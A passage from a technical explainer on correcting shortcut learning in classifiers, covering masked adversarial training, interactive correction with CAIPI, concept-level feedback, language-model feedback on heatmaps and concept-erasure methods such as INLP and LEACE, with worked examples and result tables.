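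where $\epsilon\odot m$ changes only the masked inputs, each by at most $\kappa$. The second term is the loss under the most harmful change. If the background in the bird model can take any value between −1 and 1, this loss is 0.69 for weights (2, 2), the same for the disguised model, and 0.018 for weights (4, 0). The network can no longer lower its loss by flattening a gradient at the training points. But $\kappa$ has to be large enough to reach the values that the shortcut takes where the model will be used.

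Finding the most harmful change is an optimisation problem. Heo and colleagues took two methods for solving it from research on defending networks against attacks. One searches for a harmful change by following the gradient of the loss. The other computes an upper limit on the loss over all allowed changes, which is practical only in small networks. They also tried random noise, which needs less computation.

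Their theory explains why the older gradient penalty can fail even without any intent to mislead. A zero gradient at each training point limits a function's behaviour elsewhere only if the function is very smooth. In a two-dimensional test, a network trained with the penalty had almost no gradient along the irrelevant input at any training point, yet its decision boundary curved between those points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but so much smoothing can reduce accuracy on harder tasks.

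They compared the methods on three datasets: digits with a decoy, the diseased leaves and the skin lesions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test images that a model classifies least accurately. The groups are the classes for the first two datasets, and for the lesions they also depend on whether the image contains a patch.

| Training method | Digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
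|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random noise in the region | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the most harmful change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Search plus input-gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The digit task is harder than the original Decoy MNIST because the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. This explains why neither approach worked well alone. When thousands of irrelevant pixels all predict the label, the search can't cover every way of changing them. Random noise has a related weakness, which Heo and colleagues derive for a linear model. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant inputs equal the label exactly and one relevant input equals it plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random changes of variance 1 to the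 irrelevant inputs gives the relevant input a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but only 0.10 for 90, because the model can average out the noise across them.

The gradient penalty had the opposite problem, since it weakened the network's response to the digit as well as to the decoy. When the two methods were combined, each compensated for the other's weakness.

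The gradient penalty and the combined method improved worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions but recognised fewer of the cancers, 63.2% and 70.4% compared with 79.6% for ordinary training. Their accuracy on benign lesions without a patch was higher, at 67.1% and 69.6% compared with 55.9%. A network that uses a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign can also use the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. A clinic that cares most about missed cancers would need to adjust the decision threshold before it could benefit from the better worst-group accuracy.

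### Masks for current vision models

Drawing masks by hand was one of the most laborious parts of these methods, and software can now do much of it. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) used a language model to list visible parts of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A second model then outlined those parts in the images. They used these masks to fine-tune vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, on only 1,500 photographs from half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

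They compute a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1 for each patch $p$ with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. If $S$ contains the patches that show a listed part and $\bar S$ contains the rest, the penalty combines

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p).$$

The first part increases relevance where it belongs, and the second suppresses it elsewhere. Ross's team had avoided increasing relevance with gradients, which are unbounded. A consistency loss also trains the network to keep the class it already predicts. The table shows the results when Elisha and colleagues left out one part at a time. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard models tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds.

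| Version | Standard ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 |
| Full method | 82.6 | 24.1 | 42.3 |
| Without suppression outside the parts | 82.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 |
| Without encouragement inside the parts | 81.3 | 24.1 | 42.1 |
| Without the consistency loss | 79.8 | 18.0 | 39.7 |

Suppression accounts for much of the gain on ImageNet-A. Encouragement added almost nothing on either difficult set, although it added two points on a set of drawings and other artworks. Without the consistency loss, the heatmaps matched the objects closely but accuracy on standard images dropped, another case where improving the heatmaps made the predictions worse.

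The full method's heatmaps also matched the objects better than before, but the networks were trained to do this, so accuracy on classes left out of the fine-tuning is better evidence. On ImageNet-A, accuracy on these classes rose by 8.0 points on average across four models, compared with 7.3 points for the classes in the training set, so the networks had not just learned which parts belong to particular classes. In a test with rotated objects, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.2%, compared with 44.8% for the input-gradient penalty, which the researchers had adapted to the same short fine-tuning. Having masks mattered more than how detailed they were. In a separate comparison on ObjectNet, accuracy was 41.7% with outlines of whole objects and 42.3% with part masks.

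*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) also uses masks, hiding the less important regions of a robot's visual input and aiming to improve both generalisation and the efficiency of fine-tuning. The robot's network can't use a background it never receives, whatever its gradients are. But if the mask covers something the robot needs, the network can't use that either, whereas a penalty would only discourage the network from using it.

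## Collecting corrections from users during training

A developer who doesn't yet know what the shortcut is cannot mask it in advance. In explanatory interactive learning, a user looks at the model's explanations during training and corrects the ones that look wrong. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced this approach and an algorithm called CAIPI. The approach builds on active learning, in which a program picks the examples whose labels would help the model most and a person labels them. In ordinary active learning, the person never sees the reasons for a prediction.

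### The CAIPI loop

CAIPI starts with some labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It then repeats five steps:

1. The program selects an example from the pool, often one that the model is uncertain about.
2. The model predicts a label for it.
3. An explanation method finds the parts that most influenced the prediction. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which switches parts of the example on and off, such as words or image regions, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.
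4. The user checks both the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation contains irrelevant parts, the user marks them.
5. The program turns the marks into new training examples and trains the model again.

For each marked part, the program makes $c$ copies of the example. Each copy keeps the label but replaces the marked part with random values, a chosen alternative, or the values from another example of the same class. The last option doesn't help if every example of the class contains the same shortcut, because the replacement values will contain it too.

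In the two-feature bird model, suppose that a user sees a waterbird on water, $(x_1,x_2)=(1,1)$, and marks the background. CAIPI adds the copy $(1,-1)$, still labelled as a waterbird. The average loss over the two examples is

$$\frac12\log\left(1+e^{-(w_1+w_2)}\right)+\frac12\log\left(1+e^{-(w_1-w_2)}\right).$$

For any value of $w_1$, this loss is lowest at $w_2=0$. It equals 0.36 at weights (2, 2) and 0.018 at (4, 0). CAIPI doesn't need the gradient of an explanation, so it works with any classifier and any explanation method. As with Heo and colleagues' training on changed regions, disguising the bird model doesn't lower its loss, which is also 0.36.

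### Correcting a marked corner

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small pictures of clothing with the same shortcut as in Decoy MNIST, a grey corner square whose shade reveals the class only in the training images. Suppose every boot has a square of shade 30 and every shirt has one of shade 105. The network correctly classifies a boot, but LIME highlights the corner, so the user marks it. CAIPI then adds copies of the boot with squares of shade 105, 180 and 230, all labelled "boot". A network that relies on the shade would classify the first copy as a shirt, which would raise its loss.

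| Correction | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | 48.2 |
| One copy per image | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| Three copies per image | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| Five copies per image | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.8 | 85.3 |

The original images stay in the training set, which probably explains why more copies helped. With one copy per image, the shade still indicates the class in half of the training data. With five copies, it does so in only a sixth. The program corrected every training image at once, without any user involved, so the result supports only the fifth step of the loop.

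The effect of corrections also depends on the model. Teso and Kersting ran the full loop with a simulated user on the tiny colour images that either of two rules can classify. A standard linear classifier barely responded to corrections because it could spread small weights over both rules. A version that drives most weights to zero moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favoured.

### Plant disease and the wrong background

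*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to a problem in plant research. The team photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs carried a fungus that causes leaf spot, and about half of these had visible spots. The team used both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral ones, which record many more wavelengths, including some invisible to people.

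A network trained on the hyperspectral images distinguished healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a hard task. The researchers computed heatmaps and clustered them, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done. The network used the leaf to identify healthy discs but the agar to identify infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

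A biologist on the team decided that the background is never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a gradient penalty on its last convolutional layer instead of using CAIPI's copies. To check the result, they replaced the background of the test images.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction (%) | Accuracy after correction (%) |
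|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unchanged | 99 | 95 |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50 | 82 |
| Colour, unchanged | 89 | 87 |

The four-point loss on unchanged images is expected if the network stopped using a shortcut that the test images still contain. The original network did no better than guessing with the second kind of replacement. The corrected network also lost accuracy when the background changed, so either it still partly used the agar or the artificial backgrounds disrupted it.

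The correction worked less well on the colour images. The network still used the background for some predictions under every setting the researchers tried. They attribute this to the colour camera, which doesn't record the wavelengths at which healthy and infected leaf discs differ most. A correction can stop a network from using one feature, but the network then needs another feature that predicts the label.

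### Corrections that a heatmap cannot express

A biologist can exclude the agar with a mask because it occupies its own region of the image, but a mask can't separate an object's colour from the object, since both cover the same pixels. If a network has learned to detect grey cubes when it should detect cubes of any colour, its heatmap highlights the cube, and the user sees nothing to correct.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a dataset built around this problem, with three classes of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but randomly coloured in the test images. The second class has a similar shortcut involving the material of a sphere, and the third has none. A larger version has seven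 classes, four of them with shortcuts.

They compared an ordinary network with one made of two modules. The first module turns the image into a table of each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second classifies the scene from this table. Attributions for the second module therefore refer to entries such as "grey", which a user can reject. The simulated user corrected the ordinary network by marking the relevant objects in the image, and the two-module network by supplying the true rule for each class.

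| Model and correction | Three classes, before and after (%) | Seven classes, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, corrected heatmaps | 70.3 → 70.8 | 84.5 → 89.3 |
| Two-module network, corrected concepts | 81.7 → 91.3 | 91.0 → 95.0 |

On the three-class data, correcting the heatmaps made them highlight the right objects much more clearly but hardly changed accuracy. Correcting concepts raised accuracy by almost ten points. This comparison favours concept corrections because it assumes that the user can state the full rule for a class, and such a user has little need for a trained classifier. The first module also needs labels for the attributes of objects, which Stammer and colleagues took from an existing dataset.

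A more realistic test used one instruction for all images, that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.6%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so the average for the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied considerably between training runs, but a rule that is correct for every class can evidently reduce accuracy on some of them.

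### Corrections to words

Text is easier to correct than images in one respect, because its parts already have meanings. The survey *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, a 2015 program that sorts email. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the prior odds of each category by one ratio per word. Suppose work and personal emails are equally common, a colleague's name is four times as frequent in work emails, and "baseball" is twice as frequent in personal ones. A message containing both has odds of 4 to 2 in favour of work. EluciDebug shows the user each word's contribution, so the user can specify which word to change, which relabelling the message would not do. If the user raises the ratio for "baseball" to 10, the odds become 4 to 10, and the message moves to the personal folder.

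EluciDebug's users understood the classifier better and adapted it to their needs more quickly. The survey also mentions an earlier study in which people could comment on a classifier's decisions in their own words, and they readily gave a lot of feedback. One of the survey's design principles is that a program should always act on feedback, because users may stop giving it when nothing changes. This is easy with naive Bayes, which has one adjustable number per word, but harder with a neural network, where a correction is only one of many influences on training.

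Teso and Kersting tested word corrections on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. LIME listed the words behind each prediction, and a simulated user rejected the irrelevant ones. The corrections steadily improved the explanations, both for new posts and for those the program selected. But the simulated user counted words as relevant if a statistical procedure had kept them, which it did for about a fifth of the words, and a person might well have chosen different ones.

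### Six methods under good and bad feedback

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of using the same corrections. Four penalise the influence of a marked region, and each measures that influence differently: with input gradients, Grad-CAM (a heatmap computed from the last convolutional layer), influence functions or contextual decomposition. The fifth rewards a network whose Grad-CAM heatmap matches the relevant region, and the sixth is CAIPI's method of adding copies to the training data.

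The researchers used images of digits and clothing with grey squares in the corners. Without the squares, ordinary training reached 98.8% accuracy on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. They also simulated poor feedback by marking either only half of each region or a small area that contained neither the square nor the object. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Digits, correct marks (%) | Clothing, correct marks (%) | Clothing, half marked (%) | Clothing, unrelated area marked (%) |
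|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 82.5 | 59.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| Influence penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 21.0 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 70.5 |
| Reward for the relevant region | 96.6 | 58.2 | 79.3 | 55.1 |
| CAIPI's copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 61.7 | 57.1 |

When the marks were correct, the input-gradient penalty, the influence penalty and the copies removed nearly all of the damage. The reward failed on the clothing, perhaps because a network can respond to the garment and still use the square.

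The copies gained 29 points with complete marks but only 3 with half of them, so they are an exception to Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that incomplete feedback works nearly as well as correct feedback. If a copy changes only the top half of the square, the bottom half keeps the original shade, and the network can still predict the class from it.

The contextual decomposition penalty improved performance by 12 points even when the marks were on an unrelated area, which should make no difference, so some of its benefit does not depend on what the user marked. With the influence penalty, performance collapsed. None of these tests covers a user who marks part of the object itself by mistake, which would probably do more harm.

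The input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen corrected images, considerably fewer than the copies needed. But it made training five times as long, and the influence penalty made it more than ten times as long, whereas the copies only doubled the training time. All the methods except the influence and contextual decomposition penalties could also repair a network that had already trained on the shortcut for 50 passes through the data. The penalties had an advantage that they may not have in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by the network's accuracy on test images without the shortcut, and a user who has just discovered a shortcut may have no such images.

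No method improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut was again coloured patches beside benign lesions. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the share of the patch that the heatmap highlighted from 35% to 1%. But the uncorrected network was 4.6 points more accurate when the benign test images contained patches than when they didn't, and the penalty only reduced this difference to 3.9 points. Unless benign lesions with patches are easier to recognise for some other reason, the network still used the patch even though its heatmap no longer showed it. Once the heatmaps stopped highlighting the patch, they also happened to reveal a second shortcut, the dark corners of some images.

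### Which examples to show

Active learning normally selects examples that the model is uncertain about, which is a poor way to find shortcuts because they make a model confident. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) measured this on knee X-rays in which a hospital tag was the shortcut. The tag appeared in 56% of the images with the most confident predictions, 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of the images with the least confident predictions, so a user shown only uncertain cases would rarely see it.

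Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, also found that examples the network classified confidently were more useful for correcting its heatmaps. They trained networks to classify people in photographs as male or female and simulated users who marked everything outside the person. Before correction, the background made up 74% of the heatmap. With five copies per selected image, CAIPI lowered that share to 58% when it used confident examples and raised it to 82% when it used uncertain ones.

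Accuracy, however, fell from 74.6% to 66.1% with confident examples and to 71.2% with uncertain ones. Combining CAIPI with the gradient penalty did better, with 51% of the heatmap on the background and 73.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose in only two of 22 settings, by at most 0.8 points, or about two of the 257 test images. The masks included clothing, so the networks could still rely on stereotypes about dress.

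### What real people do

Almost all the results above come from simulated users who mark exactly the right region. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, gave a correction task to 713 people. Each person saw blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, without a classifier.

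On average, people's boxes covered 76% of the face in the first experiment and 78% in the second. Coverage was higher on easy images (88% in the first experiment) than on hard ones (62%). It was also lower when the original box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), so people were less accurate when a correction mattered. If people mark shortcuts no more precisely than faces, the six-method comparison suggests that a penalty would work better than copies. The experiments could not test this because nothing was retrained.

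Pesenti and colleagues mainly tested whether the order of the images affects people's judgement. Earlier research had found that people who first see a system do well later rely on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues found only small effects. People who saw most of the errors early were slightly less likely to accept wrong boxes on hard images, and a supposed update of the model between two sessions made no difference to how often participants agreed with it.

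At the six-second limit, fifty corrections would take roughly five minutes, but correcting all 60,000 training images of clothing would take roughly 100 hours. Each medical image takes longer and needs an expert to look at it.

Explanations also influence whether people trust a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model that learned a simple rule about small images. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they did not, although the predictions were identical. Schramowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new design and 106 people, who also did not excuse wrong explanations when the predictions were correct. Interactive learning needs users to react this way, but the same reaction means that a cleaned-up heatmap could lead them to trust a model they shouldn't.

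### Corrections from other models

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can now do much of the marking. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses one to produce a map of the relevant region from a prompt such as "a photo of a digit", and trains a classifier to attend to that region. *PARIC* (2025) also uses such models to guide a classifier's attention. Both methods replace the person who draws masks, without needing to examine what the classifier has learned.

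Koebler and colleagues keep the examination. An expert writes a short description of each class, and the method then works in four steps:

1. It computes heatmaps for the training images with the most confident predictions.
2. It divides each heatmap into a few segments, grouped around the areas that raised the score of the predicted class.
3. GPT-4o compares the segments with the expert's description and judges whether each one is relevant.
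4. An input-gradient penalty on the irrelevant segments retrains the classifier.

In the knee X-ray training data, 50% of X-rays of healthy knees but only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees had a tag. The method used 256 images for correction and raised worst-group accuracy by 16 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. Balancing the groups by discarding data raised worst-group accuracy more, but it considerably lowered overall accuracy, and it requires someone to record which images contain a tag.

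The researchers repeated the test with other models. The second column gives the share of rejected segments that really contained part of a tag.

| Model that gave the feedback | Correct rejections (%) | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 20 |

Better feedback led to larger gains, but GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, which were mostly wrong, still gave more than half the gain of GPT-4o's. Rejecting segments at random would show how much of the gain came from the verdicts. In a separate check, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's choices.

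The expert's description limits what such a model can correct. GPT-4o could not tell which part of a knee shows arthritis, so it rejected only the tags. On skin images it could use a simpler rule and reject everything outside the lesion. Some experts also recognise a disease by experience and would struggle to put the signs into words.

Language models can give each other feedback in free text as well. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a teacher model comments on a student model's attempts at problems with checkable answers. The two can be copies of the same model, because the teacher sees information the student doesn't, such as the correct answer. The teacher comments on the student's answers, not on an explanation of how the student reached them, so its feedback can correct mistakes but may not reveal when a right answer came from a shortcut.

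## Penalising or removing a direction in the representation

Masks and marked words can only correct a feature that has a location in the input. A change in brightness covers the whole image, but it may still correspond to a direction $v$ in the network's representation. A developer who knows $v$ can either erase the feature from the representation, so that later layers cannot use it, or add a reliance penalty, which leaves the feature there but trains the network so that the feature does not affect the output.

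### Erasing a feature

The simplest form of erasure is a projection. If $v$ has length 1, the coordinate of an activation $z$ along $v$ is $\langle z,v\rangle$, and the projection subtracts that part:

$$z'=z-\langle z,v\rangle v.$$

The result of projecting out $v$ depends on how the developer found $v$. In the earlier example, $z_1=c+n$ and $z_2=n$, where $c$ is a feature and $n$ is noise. Projecting out the difference of means, $(1,0)$, leaves only $n$. The best probe points along $(1,-1)$. Projecting out that direction leaves the sum $z_1+z_2=c+2n$, and a new classifier can still partly recover $c$ from it.

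*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which handles this by projecting repeatedly. Each round trains a linear classifier to detect the feature in what remains, then projects out the direction the classifier uses. In the example, the second round also removes the sum and leaves nothing, so the network loses $n$ even if the main task needs it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference of means for removing gender from word representations. The single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

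*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that removes all linear information about a feature. For one feature that is either present or absent, it is

$$z'=z-\frac{\langle\Sigma^{-1}v,\;z-\mu\rangle}{\langle\Sigma^{-1}v,\;v\rangle}\,v,$$

where $v$ is the difference of means, $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction is a probe's estimate of how much of the feature an example contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along $v$. In the example, it turns $(c+n,\,n)$ into $(n,\,n)$, so it keeps the noise that a plain projection would delete from the first coordinate. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods agree when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix.

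After LEACE, examples with and without the feature have the same average activation, so no linear predictor of the feature can achieve a lower loss than a constant one, at least on the data used to fit the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the feature to remove was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

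LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. It equalises the average activations with and without a tube, so any linear score must also have the same average in both cases, even though the true rates of pneumothorax are 88% and 11%. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. He and colleagues therefore equalised the averages separately among X-rays with and without pneumothorax, which kept the AUC at 0.865. Within those two groups, their strongest attack detected the tube about as well after either method (0.767 and 0.771), so the higher AUC did not come from weaker removal there. A small neural network lost only 0.021 of AUC after LEACE, because it could still use information that a linear classifier couldn't.

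### When a probe removes the wrong feature

Methods such as INLP assume that a probe for a feature uses only that feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use other features even in ideal conditions, where the undesired feature and the task's own features occupy separate coordinates and the undesired feature's coordinates identify it perfectly. The probe then gains no accuracy by using the task's coordinates. But if those coordinates also agree with the undesired feature on the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, using them gives a larger margin, so training gives them some weight. The two-feature bird model reaches weights of (2, 2) instead of (4, 0) for the same reason.

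Suppose that a fair classifier predicts a person's profession with the score $m$, and that gender has its own coordinate $g$. If the correlation between the two tilts the gender probe to the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, projecting out that direction changes the score to

$$m-0.6\,(0.6m+0.8g)=0.64m-0.48g.$$

The classifier ignored gender before the correction and depends on it afterwards.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a language model, with classifiers that did not use the undesired feature because they were trained on examples that all had the same value of it. A good removal method would not affect such a classifier. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the undesired feature was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero.

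Stopping INLP earlier isn't a reliable solution. In a test on synthetic text where the undesired feature and the label agreed 80% of the time, changing the feature moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy first dropped, which was more than before INLP. These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after removal as evidence that the model used the property, because the drop may come from damage to other features. Adversarial branches, which also depend on a probe, failed in similar ways.

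### Penalising reliance instead

Fel and colleagues leave the feature in the representation and add a penalty to the task loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z,v)^2\right].$$

Here $\nu(z,v)$ is the attribution of the output score $s$ to the direction $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty strength. The table shows three of the forms they tested, and its last column gives the penalty for a linear readout, $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+b$.

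| Form | Attribution $\nu(z,v)$ | Penalty for a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$ | $\langle w,v\rangle^2$ |
| Gradient times input | $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle$ | $\langle w,v\rangle^2\;\mathbb{E}[\langle z,v\rangle^2]$ |
| Shuffle | $s(z_{\text{swap}})-s(z)$ | $2\,\langle w,v\rangle^2\;\text{Var}(\langle z,v\rangle)$ |

The first two entries in the last column follow because the gradient of a linear readout is $w$ everywhere. For the shuffle form, $z_{\text{swap}}$ is $z$ with its coordinate $a$ along $v$ replaced by the coordinate $\tilde a$ of another random example. The swap changes the score by $(\tilde a-a)\langle w,v\rangle$, and the average of $(\tilde a-a)^2$ is twice the variance of $a$. As long as the activations vary along $v$, all three penalties are zero exactly when $w$ and $v$ are orthogonal.

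In the bird model, $v=(0,1)$ is the background direction. For the weights (2, 2), the two gradient forms each give a penalty of 4 and the shuffle form gives 8. All three give no penalty for the weights (4, 0). With a nonlinear readout, the forms can differ in more than scale. The disguised bird model, $s=2x_1+3x_2-x_2^3$, has zero derivative along $v$ at every training point, so the gradient forms give no penalty. The shuffle form still gives 8, because it compares the scores for two real backgrounds.

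The forms also differ when the encoder is trainable, because the network can then lower the gradient-times-input penalty by shrinking $\langle z,v\rangle$, which amounts to erasing the feature. Fel and colleagues show that blocking the gradient through $\langle z,v\rangle$ prevents this.

### Class artifact compensation

Concept-level correction of image classifiers is older than this study. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a framework called class artifact compensation. It first clusters heatmaps to find a shortcut, with an extended version of Lapuschkin and colleagues' method. It then fits a concept direction to images with and without the shortcut, and moves the activations along it:

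$$z'=z+\gamma(x)\,v.$$

In the projective version, $\gamma$ brings each coordinate to its average value in images without the shortcut. This erases the shortcut at inference, without retraining. The augmentive version instead adds the shortcut during fine-tuning. It gives images of every class the average value found in images with the shortcut, so the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *From Hope to Safety* that changing the activations affects every class at once and discourages the use of the shortcut only indirectly. They instead applied the squared gradient penalty to a weighted sum of the class scores. Giving one class a weight of 1 and the others 0 corrects that class alone, so the rest can keep using a feature that is harmless for them. To correct all classes, they drew each weight at random from $-1$ and $+1$, because with equal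 weights a feature that raised one score and lowered another by the same amount would incur no penalty.

They tested the method on shortcuts confined to a specific part of the image and on two that were not: extra brightness in hand X-rays, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin images. According to the heatmaps, the concept penalty reduced attention to the shortcuts most reliably, while the input-gradient penalty tended to fail on the two without a specific location. Accuracy on images where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer would be stronger evidence than heatmaps.

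### Birds that always match their background

Fel and colleagues measured that kind of accuracy in a case where the labels could not separate the shortcut from the desired feature. They made a version of Waterbirds, a standard test of shortcut learning, by combining photographs of birds with photographs of scenes. In all 2,066 training images, waterbirds were on water and landbirds on land. The test set showed each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The encoder was DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer.

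To estimate the background direction, they used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference between the two activations:

$$v=\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|},\qquad \delta=\mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{water}}-z_{\text{land}}\right].$$

Ordinary training of the whole network reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The table gives the results with penalties, averaged over three runs. Each range covers the different forms of the penalty.

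| Encoder | Where the penalty acts | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Last layer | 93–97.7 |
| Trainable | Middle layer | 85.9–93.8 |
| Frozen, linear readout | Last layer | above 95 |
| Frozen, three-layer readout | Last layer | above 94 |

Projection, INLP and LEACE were about as accurate as the penalties when the encoder was frozen. At the middle layer of a trainable encoder, the penalties did better, and the shuffle form was the most accurate.

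A developer can easily make 64 image pairs by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, but a hospital can't easily produce the same X-ray with and without a chest tube. Kumar and colleagues recommend using such pairs in another way, to train the network to represent both images alike. Comparing this method with the penalty on the same 64 pairs would show how much the penalty adds beyond the information in the pairs.

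Other methods for Waterbirds also add a small amount of outside information. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used boxes around the birds in 1% of the training images, again with background and label perfectly correlated, and improved accuracy on waterbirds on land. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edited a trained network with only 10 cleaned images and reports that the network then relied much less on the background. The datasets and networks differ, so the accuracies are not comparable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) also reversed the task and found that networks trained to recognise the background relied on the bird. Networks can therefore rely on either feature, so a developer has to specify which one is undesired for the task.

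### Why the difference of means works better

Fel and colleagues compared two ways of estimating $v$ from the same balanced images, using the frozen encoder and the gradient-times-input penalty. The difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, and the direction of a logistic probe gave about 80%.

The two-coordinate example shows how penalising a probe's direction can fail. A penalty along $(1,-1)$ is zero for a readout with weights $(1,1)$, but the score is $c+2n$, which still depends on the feature $c$. A penalty along $(1,0)$ forces the weight on the first coordinate to zero, which removes the dependence on $c$.

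More generally, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the coordinate $\langle z,v\rangle$ and a feature that half of the examples have. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two average activations, any direction of length 1 satisfies

$$R^2(v)\times\text{Var}(\langle z,v\rangle)=\tfrac14\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $v$ points along $\Delta$, so the difference of means maximises the product of predictivity and variance. A least-squares probe maximises only predictivity. In the example, the probe's direction has an $R^2$ of 1, but the activations vary little along it, so the product is 0.5. The product for the difference of means is 1, however large the noise is.

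Fel and colleagues then raised the variance to different powers to change its weight. With a power of 0, which leaves only predictivity, worst-group accuracy was 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the power increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell beyond that. They attribute this to a readout's tendency to use coordinates that vary a lot. If the penalised coordinate hardly varies, the others can still carry information about the background.

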